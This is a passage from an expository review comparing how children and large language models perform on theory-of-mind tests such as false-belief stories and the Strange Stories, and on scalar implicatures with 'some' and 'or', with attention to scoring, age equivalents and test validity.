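Van Duijn and colleagues stayed close to the children's wording and did not tune the prompts to improve the models' results. This is only partly fair, because the same wording places different demands on a child and a model. A seven-year-old has to read the screen, remember the story and find the right keys. An instruction-tuned model receives the story as text, which is what it was trained on, and produces its answer without typing.

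Researchers could also test children and models in whichever format adds the fewest irrelevant demands for each. An adult could read the Sally-Anne story aloud, let the child point to the box or basket, and ask for a spoken explanation. Researchers could compare a base model's probabilities for "box" and "basket", and put the question directly to an instruction-tuned model. Children and models would both also need the usual control questions. Researchers should score the answer and the explanation separately, since a base model's probabilities for two words don't show whether it can explain its choice.

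The problem with this approach is that researchers have to decide which demands are irrelevant. Setting aside the ball's real location, for example, might be part of understanding Sally's belief or a separate demand. Researchers can rely less on such decisions by testing both children and models in an easy and a demanding format. If a model beats the children only when the children have to type, typing is probably the reason.

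In the group's earlier work, reported in *Theory of Mind* (2023), van Duijn, de Valk and colleagues gave Strange Stories to 44 children aged five to seven, with voice-overs, pictures and a mix of multiple-choice questions and short typed answers. They also gave 42 children aged seven to twelve a test of thoughts about thoughts. Like the children, GPT-3 did quite well overall and made more mistakes with irony, sarcasm and nested thoughts. In the later study, the same version of GPT-3 scored well above seven- and eight-year-olds on most of the Strange Stories.

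The later study's results also show why the format matters. Many models beat the children on the tests where the children had to type, but only GPT-4 clearly beat them on Imposing Memory. On that test, the children had voice-overs and drawings, could go back to earlier pages and only had to press yes or no. They were also older, and the stories were longer and unpublished, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

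### Whether the tests measure the same ability in children

Even under ideal conditions, averaging these tests makes sense only if they measure something in common. In 2017, psychologists examined six widely used tests of advanced theory of mind in school-age children and adolescents and found no clear common ability behind them. Second-order false-belief tests had acceptable internal consistency, meaning that children who did well on some items tended to do well on others. Internal consistency was poor for the Eyes Test, in which people judge a mental state from a photograph of someone's eyes. Once the psychologists took children's comprehension of the items into account, scores rose with age on only one test.

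Age equivalents are hard to interpret if older children do better mainly because they understand the stories better. A model that performs like a nine-year-old may then match a nine-year-old in reading comprehension rather than theory of mind. O'Hare, Bremner and colleagues (2009), in *A Clinical Assessment Tool for Advanced Theory of Mind Performance*, found that scores on the Strange Stories rose with age in 140 children aged 5 to 12, the youngest of whom earned about a third of the possible points. But that rise alone doesn't show whether the children's theory of mind or their comprehension improved.

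The evidence for the Strange Stories is more favourable. *Measuring theory of mind across middle childhood* (2016) reports that the stories and a test based on silent film clips together gave a reliable measure of theory of mind, and that children's results were stable over a month. A common factor across a written and a filmed test is harder to explain by reading ability alone. However, *What does the Strange Stories test measure?* (2023) notes that recent analyses had cast doubt on the stories' links with related tests. In another study, of 207 adults, most links between theory-of-mind tests were very weak. The strongest was between the Strange Stories and higher-order false belief, two kinds of test that van Duijn and colleagues used.

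The models' results were similarly inconsistent across tests. GPT-3 scored low on the false-belief stories but well above the children on the Strange Stories. GPT-3.5 outscored the children on both, yet did worse than every other instruction-tuned model on Imposing Memory. A model's average score hides these differences, so it is a poor guide to how the model would do on another test of theory of mind.

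### Is instruction tuning like upbringing?

All the models that approached or passed the children's overall average were large and instruction-tuned. Van Duijn and colleagues explain this by comparing instruction tuning with the way children grow up. When children talk in the cooperative way Grice described, their reward is being understood and included. Instruction tuning similarly rewards a model for replies that suit the user and the situation. The researchers suggest that both kinds of reward may improve the ability to coordinate with another person's perspective, and that this improvement raises scores on theory-of-mind tests.

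They also cite evidence that models acquire most of their abilities while learning to predict text, and that even a little instruction tuning teaches them to use these abilities in the expected format. A simpler explanation, then, is that tuning may improve test scores by making a model answer the question, without making it better at reasoning about beliefs. In Hu and Frank's terms, tuning would reduce the task demands.

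The study's closest comparisons give the upbringing idea little support. Falcon-instruct did worse than base Falcon on second-order false belief. GPT-davinci, a base model, beat the children on the first-order story, while GPT-3, a tuned model of the same size from the same developer, scored low. However, GPT-3 did much better on the Strange Stories. The comparisons are imperfect because the base models had to complete sentences and were given the correct answer before explaining it, but they suggest that tuning did not improve performance on every test.

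Flan-T5 is another difficulty, because rewards for cooperative communication can't explain how well it did. Its developers tuned it on example answers to a large collection of tasks, without rewarding it for replies that people preferred. It still beat the children on the harder Strange Stories and matched them at the highest level of Imposing Memory.

A better test would tune several copies of one base model. One copy could learn to answer questions about arithmetic and geography in the right format, while another learned from conversations in which a good reply depends on what the other person knows. If both improved equally on false-belief stories, the more likely explanation would be that they had learned the format. If the second improved more, including under probability scoring, that would support the comparison with upbringing.

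The simpler explanation may also apply to children. Westra argues that conversation teaches them what the question about Sally means, and instruction tuning could do something similar for a model. If so, conversation and tuning would both improve performance on the test, but neither improvement would show that the ability to represent beliefs had grown.

### Tests validated on people

Van Duijn and colleagues do not claim that the successful models have theory of mind as people do. They describe the tests as quick probes that work for people because decades of research have linked the scores to a range of everyday social and cognitive abilities. Nobody had established such links for models, so the same score could mean much less for a model than for a child.

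A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Researchers dispute the construct validity of theory of mind tests even for children. Van Dijk explains that some researchers think theory of mind is essentially a social ability, which tests with no real social purpose may miss.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) described the evidence on theory of mind in models as mixed and found that the growing number of evaluations had not brought agreement. In a follow-up to their own study, Van Duijn and colleagues combined stories with images. They got some surprisingly strong results on heavily obscured stories and concluded that the tests needed closer examination. A model that answers correctly when much of the story is hard to make out may be relying on something other than the characters'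 beliefs.

To validate the tests for models, researchers would need to show that scores predict behaviour outside the tests. For example, they could have a model explain a change of plan to two users, only one of whom has heard about it. A model that tracks beliefs should tell the uninformed user what has changed and avoid repeating it to the other. If models with higher false-belief scores did this more reliably, even after accounting for general ability, that would be some evidence that the scores measure something like what they measure in children.

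## The finding that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on false-belief tests

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of its false-belief tasks, which Kosinski equated with the performance of six-year-olds. This is the best-known claim about a language model's mental age, although the study tested no children. Kosinski took the children's scores from the review by Wellman and colleagues, whereas van Duijn and colleagues recruited pupils for their comparison. A journal published Kosinski's study in 2024, but the result is for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

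### Forty tasks with 16 questions each

A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the original stories. Twenty of the 40 tasks resemble the Sally-Anne story, and the other 20 involve a container whose label doesn't match its contents. In one of these, Sam finds a bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and she reads the label without looking inside.

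The models had to complete two sentences about each story. One describes what Sam sees the bag is full of when she opens it, and the correct completion is "popcorn". This checks whether the model has followed the story. In the other, Sam phones a friend to say what the bag she has found is full of, and the correct completion is "chocolate" because she believes the bag contains chocolate.

A model could get both answers right without considering what Sam has seen, for example by assuming that characters are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three versions of each story in which the character's belief is true. For the popcorn story, they were:

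- Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label.
- The label is correct.
- A cousin tells Sam what is really in the bag, and Sam believes it.

He then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four versions. This made eight stories with two questions each, and a model solved the task only if it answered all 16 correctly.

GPT-3-davinci-003, a model from November 2022, solved 90% of the tasks in their original form and 60% after Kosinski revised them on reviewers' advice. Also requiring correct answers to the true-belief stories lowered its score to 20%. GPT-4's score fell less over the same changes, from 95% to 75%.

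Kosinski also gave GPT-4 the popcorn story one sentence at a time. At first it predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction moved towards chocolate when the story mentioned the false label, and became almost certain once the story made clear that Sam didn't look inside. Its prediction about the bag's actual contents stayed the same.

### How 75% became six years old

Wellman and colleagues fitted a curve from which a researcher can read off an age equivalent. Children's odds of answering correctly (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) are even at about 44 months and multiply by 2.94 with each further year. The age at which children get a proportion p right is therefore

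age in months = 44 + 12 × log[p/(1 − p)] / log 2.94

For p = 0.75 this gives 56 months, or four years and eight months. By age six, children on this curve would answer more than 90% of questions correctly. Kosinski cites the review as the source of the children's scores, but it is unclear how he arrived at age six.

The table compares Kosinski's ages with the ages on the curve. The March 2023 figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*.

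| Model | Version of the study | Tasks solved | Kosinski's age | Age on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-001 | March 2023 | 40% | 3½ | 3 years 3 months |
| GPT-3-davinci-002 | March 2023 | 70% | 6 | 4 years 5 months |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | March 2023 | 90% | 7 | 5 years 8 months |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | Final | 20% | Below 3 | Under 2½ |
| GPT-4 | Final | 75% | 6 | 4 years 8 months |

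GPT-3-davinci-003 went from seven years old to less than three because Kosinski changed the stories and the scoring.

The scoring also makes it hard to determine what age of child GPT-4 matched. Wellman and colleagues used the proportion of false-belief questions that children answered correctly, and many of the studies they pooled had excluded children who failed the control questions. GPT-4 failed a whole task if it got any of the 16 questions wrong. If its mistakes were independent, it would have needed to answer about 98% of the questions correctly to solve 75% of the tasks, which corresponds to an age over seven on the curve. Depending on the scoring, the same answers could therefore match those of children under five or over seven.

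No children have taken Kosinski's tasks under his scoring, so better arithmetic would not settle whether GPT-4 matches six-year-olds. Children might do poorly. Huemer and colleagues, whom Kosinski cites, have studied a tendency among four- to six-year-olds to make mistakes about true beliefs.

An age equivalent also depends on which children were tested. In the review, Australian children's odds of answering correctly were 2.27 times those of American children of the same age, whose odds were 1.48 times those of Japanese children. On the curve, the difference between the Australian and Japanese children equals about 13 months of age. Telling children that someone moved the object to trick the character improves their performance by the equivalent of about seven months.

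### Why a model's age can mislead

A six-year-old who passes a false-belief test can usually also hold a conversation, keep a secret for a while, and explain to a friend something that friend missed. Describing a model as equivalent to a six-year-old suggests that it has these abilities too, but its training may have produced a different combination.

GPT-4's scores differ from the usual pattern in children. It solved 90% of the tasks about misleading containers but only 60% of those about moved objects. Wellman and colleagues compared the same two kinds of story across 362 groups of results and found no significant difference in children's performance. On their curve of scores by age, GPT-4's score matches that of children aged five years and eight months for containers and just over four years for moved objects. With only 20 tasks of each kind, some of this gap may be due to chance.

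Kosinski thought that both kinds of task relied on one ability, because the models' scores on them correlated at 0.98. But most of the 11 models solved few or no tasks of either kind. The correlation could arise just because GPT-4 was better than the older models at almost everything.

Models and children can also fail for opposite reasons. Three-year-olds typically answer as if Sally knew what they know. GPT-3-davinci-003 failed most of the tasks it had still been passing when the true-belief stories were included, so it probably often gave characters false beliefs when they had good reason to believe the truth. Ranking the model below three-year-olds hides this difference.

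### The transparent bag

Soon after Kosinski posted the first version of his study, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) showed that small changes to the tasks could easily change the results. Ullman wrote eight variations of two of the tasks in which the character should no longer be mistaken. In one, the popcorn bag is made of transparent plastic, but GPT-3-davinci-003 still predicted that Sam would think it contained chocolate.

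Kosinski acknowledged that criticism of this kind had helped him improve the study, but he disputed Ullman's conclusion. He argued that eight failures on variations of two tasks do not show how often a model fails. He also argued that the model might have trouble understanding transparency rather than beliefs, much as disadvantaged children got an intelligence test item wrong because they did not know what a regatta was.

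Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues examined these errors more closely in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025). Keller and Eisenmann report in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that Pi and colleagues found many of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of the world, and that spelling out the physical implications corrected many of them.

How well this defends the models depends on what the researcher adds to the story. A model told that Sam can see the popcorn must still infer that she believes the bag contains popcorn, but a model told that Sam knows what is in the bag has been given the answer. Even the first addition helps with more than physics, since working out what another person can see is arguably part of theory of mind.

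Hu and colleagues point to an experiment in which people also did worse on stories altered in this way, though the models did worse still. Six-year-olds might therefore get some of the altered stories wrong too.

In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter replying to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation for the transparent-bag error. Developers may have trained models on false-belief tests, and a model that had learned the pattern would find false beliefs in any story that looked similar. Pang and colleagues recommend tests with a completely different structure, not just new names and objects.

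There is some evidence that training can have this effect. In *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, Sarangi and Salam (2026) trained small models on several theory-of-mind tests by rewarding correct answers. The models improved on tests like those used in training, but not reliably on different ones.

### 41 models and 192 balanced passages

Kosinski tested 11 models, and the successful ones were closed, so outside researchers could not inspect their training text. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models that anyone can download. They wanted to know how much of people's performance a system could reproduce by learning which words tend to follow which.

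They used 12 stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each story had 16 versions, which combined four choices:

- whether the first character sees the move;
- whether the last sentence is about what the character thinks or where the character looks;
- which location the story mentions first;
- which location it mentions last.

Every combination appears once for each story, making 192 passages, and each passage mentions both locations twice. A model that always named the last location mentioned would therefore get half the passages right.

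The researchers used probability scoring. If John put a book in a box and someone moved it to a basket, they calculated

log odds = log P("box") − log P("basket")

for the word that completes "John looks for the book in the". The result should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it.

For 14 of the 41 models, the log odds varied reliably with what the character had seen. The average model got 56.4% of passages right and the best got 74.5%. People, who each read one passage, got 82.7% right. The formula based on Wellman's curve would give these adults a mental age of five, which is another reason not to convert scores on one test into ages from another.

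Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a significant difference once the researchers took size into account. The trend was uneven, and the best models, with 13 billion parameters, were not the largest.

To see whether word prediction could explain people's answers, Trott and colleagues first predicted those answers from a model's log odds and a few features of the passage. They then added whether the character had seen the move. This substantially improved the prediction for all 41 models, so the models' probabilities had not captured everything that people took from this fact.

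This suggests that people use something these models did not learn from text, even though the models had seen far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. It does not show that word prediction could never produce human performance. The researchers left out the strongest closed models because too little is known about how their developers made them.

Word prediction explained an effect of the verb "thinks" much better. Both people and models were more likely to name the original location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The effect in people was about as large as the average effect in the models. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often introduces something uncertain or false, and that readers and models can both learn this from ordinary language.

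A test that used "thinks" and had only false-belief stories would therefore reward a habit that has little to do with following the story. In true-belief stories, the same habit leads to wrong answers. Kosinski's standard sentences avoided "thinks". Children may be less affected by the word, since Wellman and colleagues found no significant difference among questions about what a character would think, say or know, or where the character would look.

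### What would count as having theory of mind

Hu and colleagues think researchers disagree about these results partly because "having theory of mind" can mean either giving the answers that people give or reaching them by the same kind of computation. They compare this with multiplication, where a program that looks up every product in a stored table gives the same answers as a person who works them out, as long as the table contains the numbers. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in models concerns their answers, while critics such as Ullman alter the stories to find out how the models reach those answers.

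Kosinski puts more weight on behaviour. Like Turing, he notes that people never verify that others really think, and he argues that the difference between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it matters little in practice.

That argument is most convincing when the behaviour covers a wide range of situations. A model that responded appropriately to what people knew in every new situation would be useful however it did so. Forty stories of two kinds cannot show that a model would do this, and knowing how the model reached its answers would help predict what it would do in other situations.

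Hu and colleagues prefer to ask whether a model computes its answers the way people do, but this standard is hard to apply because psychologists disagree about how people work out what others think. People may reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or respond more directly to what they see. A model could match one of these processes and not the others.

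Even researchers who agree on a definition of theory of mind may fail to measure it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because people keep forks there. Swapping the locations, as Kosinski did, exposes this shortcut. Training on published examples that earlier versions failed is harder to detect. A closed model that now answers the transparent-bag example correctly may have improved generally or learned that example, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing open models that do not change.

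Turning a puppet show into text can also mislead a model. A child who watches Sam pick up a sealed bag isn't told that Sam can't taste what is inside. If a written story includes this detail, a cooperative reader may wonder why and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. Part of the model's difficulty could then come from assuming, as Grice would expect a listener to, that the detail was included for a reason.

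### Tests in which the model has to act

False-belief stories test whether a model can predict what someone else will do, but in conversation the model also has to decide what to do itself, based on what the other person knows. According to *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), Riemer and colleagues found in 2025 that models did much worse when they had to apply theory of mind in a repeated game.

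Ackerman designed a game to test such decisions separately. The model plays a character in a room where people move objects between containers, leave and come back. At the end of a turn, one character must name what is in a particular container, and a right answer earns a point for that character's team. Before that, the model can tell someone something or ask someone a question, with a half-point penalty for either, or it can pass without a penalty.

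Suppose the model's teammate sees a ball go into a box and leaves. Someone then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. If the teammate has to name what is in the box, the model should pay to tell them about the banana. If nobody touched the box, the teammate is already right and the model should pass. If an opponent has the false belief, the model should pass or lie. In other scenarios, the model has left the room and should ask its teammate what happened.

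Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people recruited from online groups about AI alignment. The results depended heavily on whether the models could write out their reasoning before acting:

| | Judging what others know or intend | Recognising its own lack of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Models older than GPT-5, without reasoning | About chance | About chance |
| Best recent models, without reasoning | Human level | About chance |
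| Best recent models, with reasoning | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |

Even some older models did well at judging others when they could reason first. Without reasoning, models often told a teammate something the teammate already knew, which in Grice's terms is giving more information than the exchange required. Kosinski's stories would not reveal this, because they never require a model to decide whether to speak.

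Ackerman also checked whether the successful models were tracking what others knew. Models that answered without reasoning became less accurate when there were extra changes in what a character knew or believed, but extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had little effect. A model that relied on surface features of the description would be less likely to show this pattern.

Wellman and colleagues found no such gap between knowing about others and knowing about oneself in children, who learn to recognise their own past false beliefs at about the same age as other people's. The comparison is loose because Ackerman's task tests present ignorance rather than past error, but the gap is another example of how a model can match people on one skill without having a related one.

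Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, used a game in which two players must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. To take an invented example, a baker and a farmer might see "oven", "tractor", "wheat" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "wheat", which suits both.
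- If only the baker knows the other's profession, they should choose "tractor", because the farmer has no reason to think of baking.
- If neither knows, they should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either profession.

The researchers told both players which of these situations they were in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models, made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two. It did poorly in the third unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. When only one player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in about 20% to 30% of games, compared with the 6% expected from random choices. The informed player often acted as if the other had the same information.

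Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because it had also written the scenarios and chosen the words, so its judgment of which word suited both professions was bound to agree with the answer key. Its failures when neither player knew anything about the other are more informative, because they occurred despite this advantage.

Neither study tested children, so the results have no age equivalents. Ackerman used the ten adults only to confirm that the game was clear and playable, and warned against detailed comparisons with them.

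### From a character's belief to a speaker's intention

If a model matches children's false-belief scores, we can reasonably say that it is correct about as often as those children when asked what characters think in short stories that state who saw what. If it also passes controls like Kosinski's, its answers probably depend on what the character saw or heard. Listeners sometimes need to consider what a speaker has seen or heard, for example to tell whether David's father is being ironic about the cake with eggshells in it.

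But false-belief questions are directly about a belief that the story has pointed out, not about what anybody means. To understand the father's remark, a listener has to notice that his knowledge matters, connect it with what he said, and work out what he wants David to understand. A model might answer correctly when asked what the father believes and still take the compliment literally.

Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with 1,907 people and found that scores on related tests can differ in this way. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but poorly on faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 could make the necessary inference but tended not to commit to it. LLaMA2, a weaker model, beat people on faux pas,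 apparently because it tended to answer that speakers were ignorant whether or not they were.

A more direct test would use the same story to ask about both belief and meaning. In one version the father sees the eggshells go into the cake, and in another he enters the kitchen afterwards. The researcher would ask what he believes about the cake and whether his compliment is sincere. If a model's answer about his belief changed between versions but its interpretation of the compliment did not, the model would be tracking what he knew without using it to interpret what he said.

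## Children and reasoning models that read "some" and "or" literally

When a teacher says "Some of the students passed", listeners usually conclude that not all of them did. This is a scalar implicature, so called because "some" belongs to a scale of increasingly strong words: some, many, most, all. Guasti, Chierchia and colleagues (2005), in *Why children and adults sometimes (but not always) compute implicatures*, describe the reasoning behind such a sentence roughly like this:

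1. The teacher could have said "All of the students passed". That would have been more informative, because if all of them passed then some did, but not the other way round.
2. A cooperative speaker who knew the stronger statement to be true would have made it. So the teacher either knows it is false or doesn't know whether it is true.
3. The teacher has marked the exams and knows the results.
4. So not all of the students passed.

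A teacher who had marked only half the papers could say the same sentence without implying anything about the rest.

The literal meaning of "some" is compatible with "all". A speaker who says "Some of them left" can add "In fact, they all did" without contradiction, but not "In fact, none of them did". Similarly, "or" in logic allows both options, though someone offered tea or coffee will usually assume they can't have both. A listener who takes these words literally may miss what the speaker meant, but makes no logical mistake.

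### Children who agree that some elephants have trunks

Noveck (2001), in *When children are more logical than adults*, asked French speakers whether they agreed with sentences that were true but weaker than they could have been, such as "Some elephants have trunks". Eight-year-olds agreed 89% of the time, ten-year-olds 85% and adults 41%, according to the slides for a later talk by Noveck, *What children reveal about the enrichment of sentence meaning*. Only 15 adults took part, but Bott and Noveck later also found 41% agreement among 32 adults who judged sentences like "Some cows are mammals".

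The 2001 study found the same pattern with "might". Participants saw two open boxes, one holding a parrot and a bear and the other only a parrot, and learned that a closed box had the same contents as one of them. The closed box had to contain a parrot, so "There might be a parrot in the box" was true but too weak. Seven- and nine-year-olds accepted this statement significantly more often than adults. Noveck also found that training on this task could make adults stop drawing the implicature, so a literal answer doesn't show that a person can't draw it.

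Adults' answers vary a good deal between studies. Guasti and colleagues report that adults drew the implicature from "some" 93% of the time in a study by Papafragou and Musolino whose task did not rely on general knowledge about things like elephants. The gap between children and adults therefore depends on the task as well as age.

### Why children accept the weaker word

Children may read "some" literally because they don't think of "all" when they hear it. Barner, Brooks and Bale (2011), in *Accessing the unsaid*, tested this by showing four-year-olds pictures in which, for example, all three animals were reading. The children tended to accept "Only some of the animals are reading" but rejected "Only the cat and the dog are reading". Both sentences are false, and in both "only" signals that an alternative is ruled out. The second names individual animals, which makes it easy to think of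 the third animal.

Young children know the word "all" and when to use it. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* (2021) describes a study in which Italian children aged three to five used "all" correctly 95% of the time and never described a complete set with "some". So if children fail to think of "all", it must be mainly when they are listening. Katsos (2017) lists studies in which mentioning "all" led to more implicatures, as this explanation predicts.

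Children may also think of the stronger word but run out of working memory while comparing the two statements. Bott and Noveck found that adults who called "Some cows are mammals" false took longer than those who called it true. De Neys and Schaeken (2007) found that adults accepted such sentences more often when they had to remember something else at the same time. But in other experiments adults drew scalar implicatures without delay when the alternatives were obvious.

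Pouscoulous, Noveck and colleagues (2007) made the task easier for children. In their first experiment, participants judged whether "Some turtles are in the boxes" was right when all the turtles were in them. Nine- and ten-year-olds gave the literal answer 92% of the time and adults 53%, so unfamiliar facts about the world did not cause the children's literal answers. In the second experiment, children arranged tokens to match requests such as "I would like some of the boxes to have a token". Of 34 four-year-olds, 25 acted as if "some" meant "not all".

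The researchers concluded that children's ability to draw implicatures depends on the task's demands and has no fixed starting age. However, they had also switched to a different French word for "some" and removed the distracting animals. The children also heard requests with "all" and "none", which could have reminded them of the stronger word, "all". Their success is therefore compatible with both explanations.

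Guasti and colleagues likewise found that seven-year-olds drew the implicature as often as adults when a story gave them all the relevant evidence. Explicit training also helped, but for most children the effect did not outlast the session.

### What a third answer changed

Children might also notice that a statement is too weak but not think the problem is serious enough to call it wrong. Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, tested this explanation with five- and six-year-olds in England. The children watched short animations and judged descriptions by Mr. Caveman, a cartoon character who was learning English. In one animation, a mouse picked up all the carrots, and Mr. Caveman said it had picked up some of them.

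When the children could answer only "right" or "wrong", they rejected such statements 26% of the time. All 20 adults objected every time, though sometimes indirectly. The children did about as poorly with statements that left out an object, rejecting 31% of them. One example was "The dog painted the triangle" when it had also painted a heart. This counts against the idea that the children just hadn't thought of the word "all", because the heart was in plain view.

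Another 18 children saw the same animations but rewarded Mr. Caveman with a small, big or huge strawberry. The table shows how often they gave each reward for statements with "some" or "all".

| Mr. Caveman's statement | Small | Big | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| True but too weak | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| False | 95% | 0% | 5% |

The children used the middle strawberry only for the weak statements, so they were not choosing it just because they liked it. Adults used it for every weak statement. Most of the children who had answered "right" in the first experiment may therefore have noticed the problem too. Katsos and Bishop suggest that children may find it harder than adults to express a partial objection such as "yes, but he also painted the heart".

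This result may not hold for every three-point test. Panzeri and Foppolo's preschoolers, who had three medals to choose from, gave gold to almost half of the answers with too little information. But other evidence suggests that yes-or-no answers are a poor guide to what people notice. *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations* (2019) reports that social context affected tolerance when participants gave yes-or-no judgements but not when they gave graded ones.

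Tolerance of weak statements does not explain Barner's result, because "Only some of the animals are reading" was false, not just weak. Children may have more than one difficulty, and different tests may expose different ones.

As on the Conversational Violations Test, a child can notice that "some" is a poor description without drawing an implicature. Katsos and Bishop point out that a child who has watched the mouse take every carrot need only think that Mr. Caveman should have said "all". Even choosing a picture to match his words, which another group of children did correctly 83% of the time for "some", requires only a sense of which picture the words describe best. The token task is better evidence of implicature because the words don't describe an existing situation, so the child can't judge how well they fit one and has to decide what the speaker wants.

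### Reasoning models become more literal

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, often called thinking, before answering. Some let the user switch the thinking off or limit its length. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used these settings to find out how thinking affects the way a model interprets "some" and "or". They tested 40 open and seven closed models.

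In a typical item, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model must say whether it would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". A "yes" means the model has drawn the implicature. For most models, the researchers compared answers given with and without thinking. Because the same model gave both sets of answers, its size and training can't explain the difference.

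Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Four became less literal, and the rest showed no significant change or changed in only one answer format. On 300 test items with "some", the open model Qwen3-8B drew the implicature 38.8% of the time without thinking and 1.1% with it. GPT-5's rate fell by about 20 percentage points for each word from the lowest to the highest thinking setting.

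Thinking did not make the models worse at every kind of implied meaning. Some items tested indirect answers. For example, someone asked "Do you want a new challenge?" replies that they have been bored at work. On one set of these items, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points, and none of the 14 models tested got significantly worse.

Part of the change on "some" and "or" may come from how the question was worded. When Kou and colleagues reworded it so that answering "no" showed the implicature, thinking made Qwen3-8B appear 22.7 points less literal. Thinking may therefore have made this model more inclined to answer "no". With the reworded question, GPT-5's drop shrank to a non-significant 3.4 points, but thinking still made Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open model, 31.7 points more literal.

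The researchers also tried a version with three answers, and 21 of 24 models became more literal on at least one of the words. This version avoids any preference for "yes" or "no", but the models have to decide whether the second sentence must be true if the first is. That is close to a logic question, for which the literal answer is correct.

### Where the implicature disappears

Kou and colleagues cut off models' written reasoning at different points and made them answer immediately, to find out when the interpretation changed. Qwen3-8B drew the implicature from "some" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after the first 128 tokens, and 1.1% at the end. The researchers describe this as entertaining the implicature and then cancelling it. The rate rose and then fell in several other models too, but in the larger Qwen3-32B it only fell, mostly after the first 128 tokens.

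They also counted individual pieces of reasoning, and in 67.4% of those from Qwen3-8B, at least one early cut produced the implicature but the final answer was literal. This is weaker evidence than the averages because each piece was cut at up to eight points. A model with a 15% chance of drawing the implicature at each of eight cuts would do so at least once 73% of the time, even if its interpretation never changed.

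In one printed example, the model had to judge whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It wrote that all elephants are mammals, so "some" is true but not very precise. It then wrote that the description only had to be good, not the best, and leaned towards "yes". When the researchers cut off the reasoning soon afterwards, the model answered "yes".

No particular phrase marked the change. The researchers had predicted that words such as "technically" would come just before it, but they did so in only 20.6% of the pieces of Qwen3-8B's reasoning in which the answer changed. The researchers also caution that cutting off the text shows how the text affects the answer, not what interpretation the model holds internally.

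### The same literal answer for different reasons

Giving a model an age based on its error rate would be misleading, because turning on thinking can make the same model look younger. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B took "some" literally about 61% of the time, which would put it between Noveck's ten-year-olds and adults. With thinking, it did so about 99% of the time, more often than Noveck's eight-year-olds. The test items differed from Noveck's, so neither comparison is exact.

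Training can also make models read "some" more literally, whereas children read it less literally as they grow older. The base version of OLMo-3 drew the implicature from "some" 75.6% of the time. After its developers trained it on examples of written reasoning, this fell to 39.7%, even when it answered without reasoning first. Training the same base model for mathematics alone left the rate at 78.2%. But a version of another model trained on written reasoning drew the implicature about twice as often as its base model.

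None of the explanations for children's answers fits the models well. In the elephant example, the model had clearly thought of "all". Kou and colleagues also found evidence against tolerance, although the model's remark about precision sounds like it. They used a three-point scale modelled on Katsos and Bishop's. Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters rated sentences like the elephant one "completely right" at least 95% of the time, with or without thinking, whereas the children had almost always chosen the middle reward. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models' middle option was "a bit wrong", which is harsher than the children's middle reward, a big strawberry.

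Limited memory doesn't explain the models' answers either. Putting 2,048 words of unrelated text before the question made Qwen3-8B more literal but Qwen3-14B less so. If thinking provided extra working memory, it should have produced more implicatures, but it produced fewer.

Models may instead be treating the question as a logic problem, as Noveck's adults may have done after training. An experiment by Kou and colleagues gives some support for this. Qwen3.5-9B drew the implicature from "some" 1.3% of the time when it reasoned normally, and 44.9% of the time when they started its reasoning with a sentence about what the speaker intended. A neutral sentence of the same length raised the rate only to 11.5%.

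Researchers could separate these explanations by giving children and models the same scenes and varying one thing at a time. If listeners drew more implicatures after hearing "all" mentioned, they had probably not thought of "all" on their own. If they objected to a description on a three-point scale but accepted it in a yes-or-no task, they had been tolerating it. Researchers could also ask listeners to put tokens in some of five boxes. A listener who filled all five would be taking "some" literally, and tolerance could not explain the response because there would be no description to judge.

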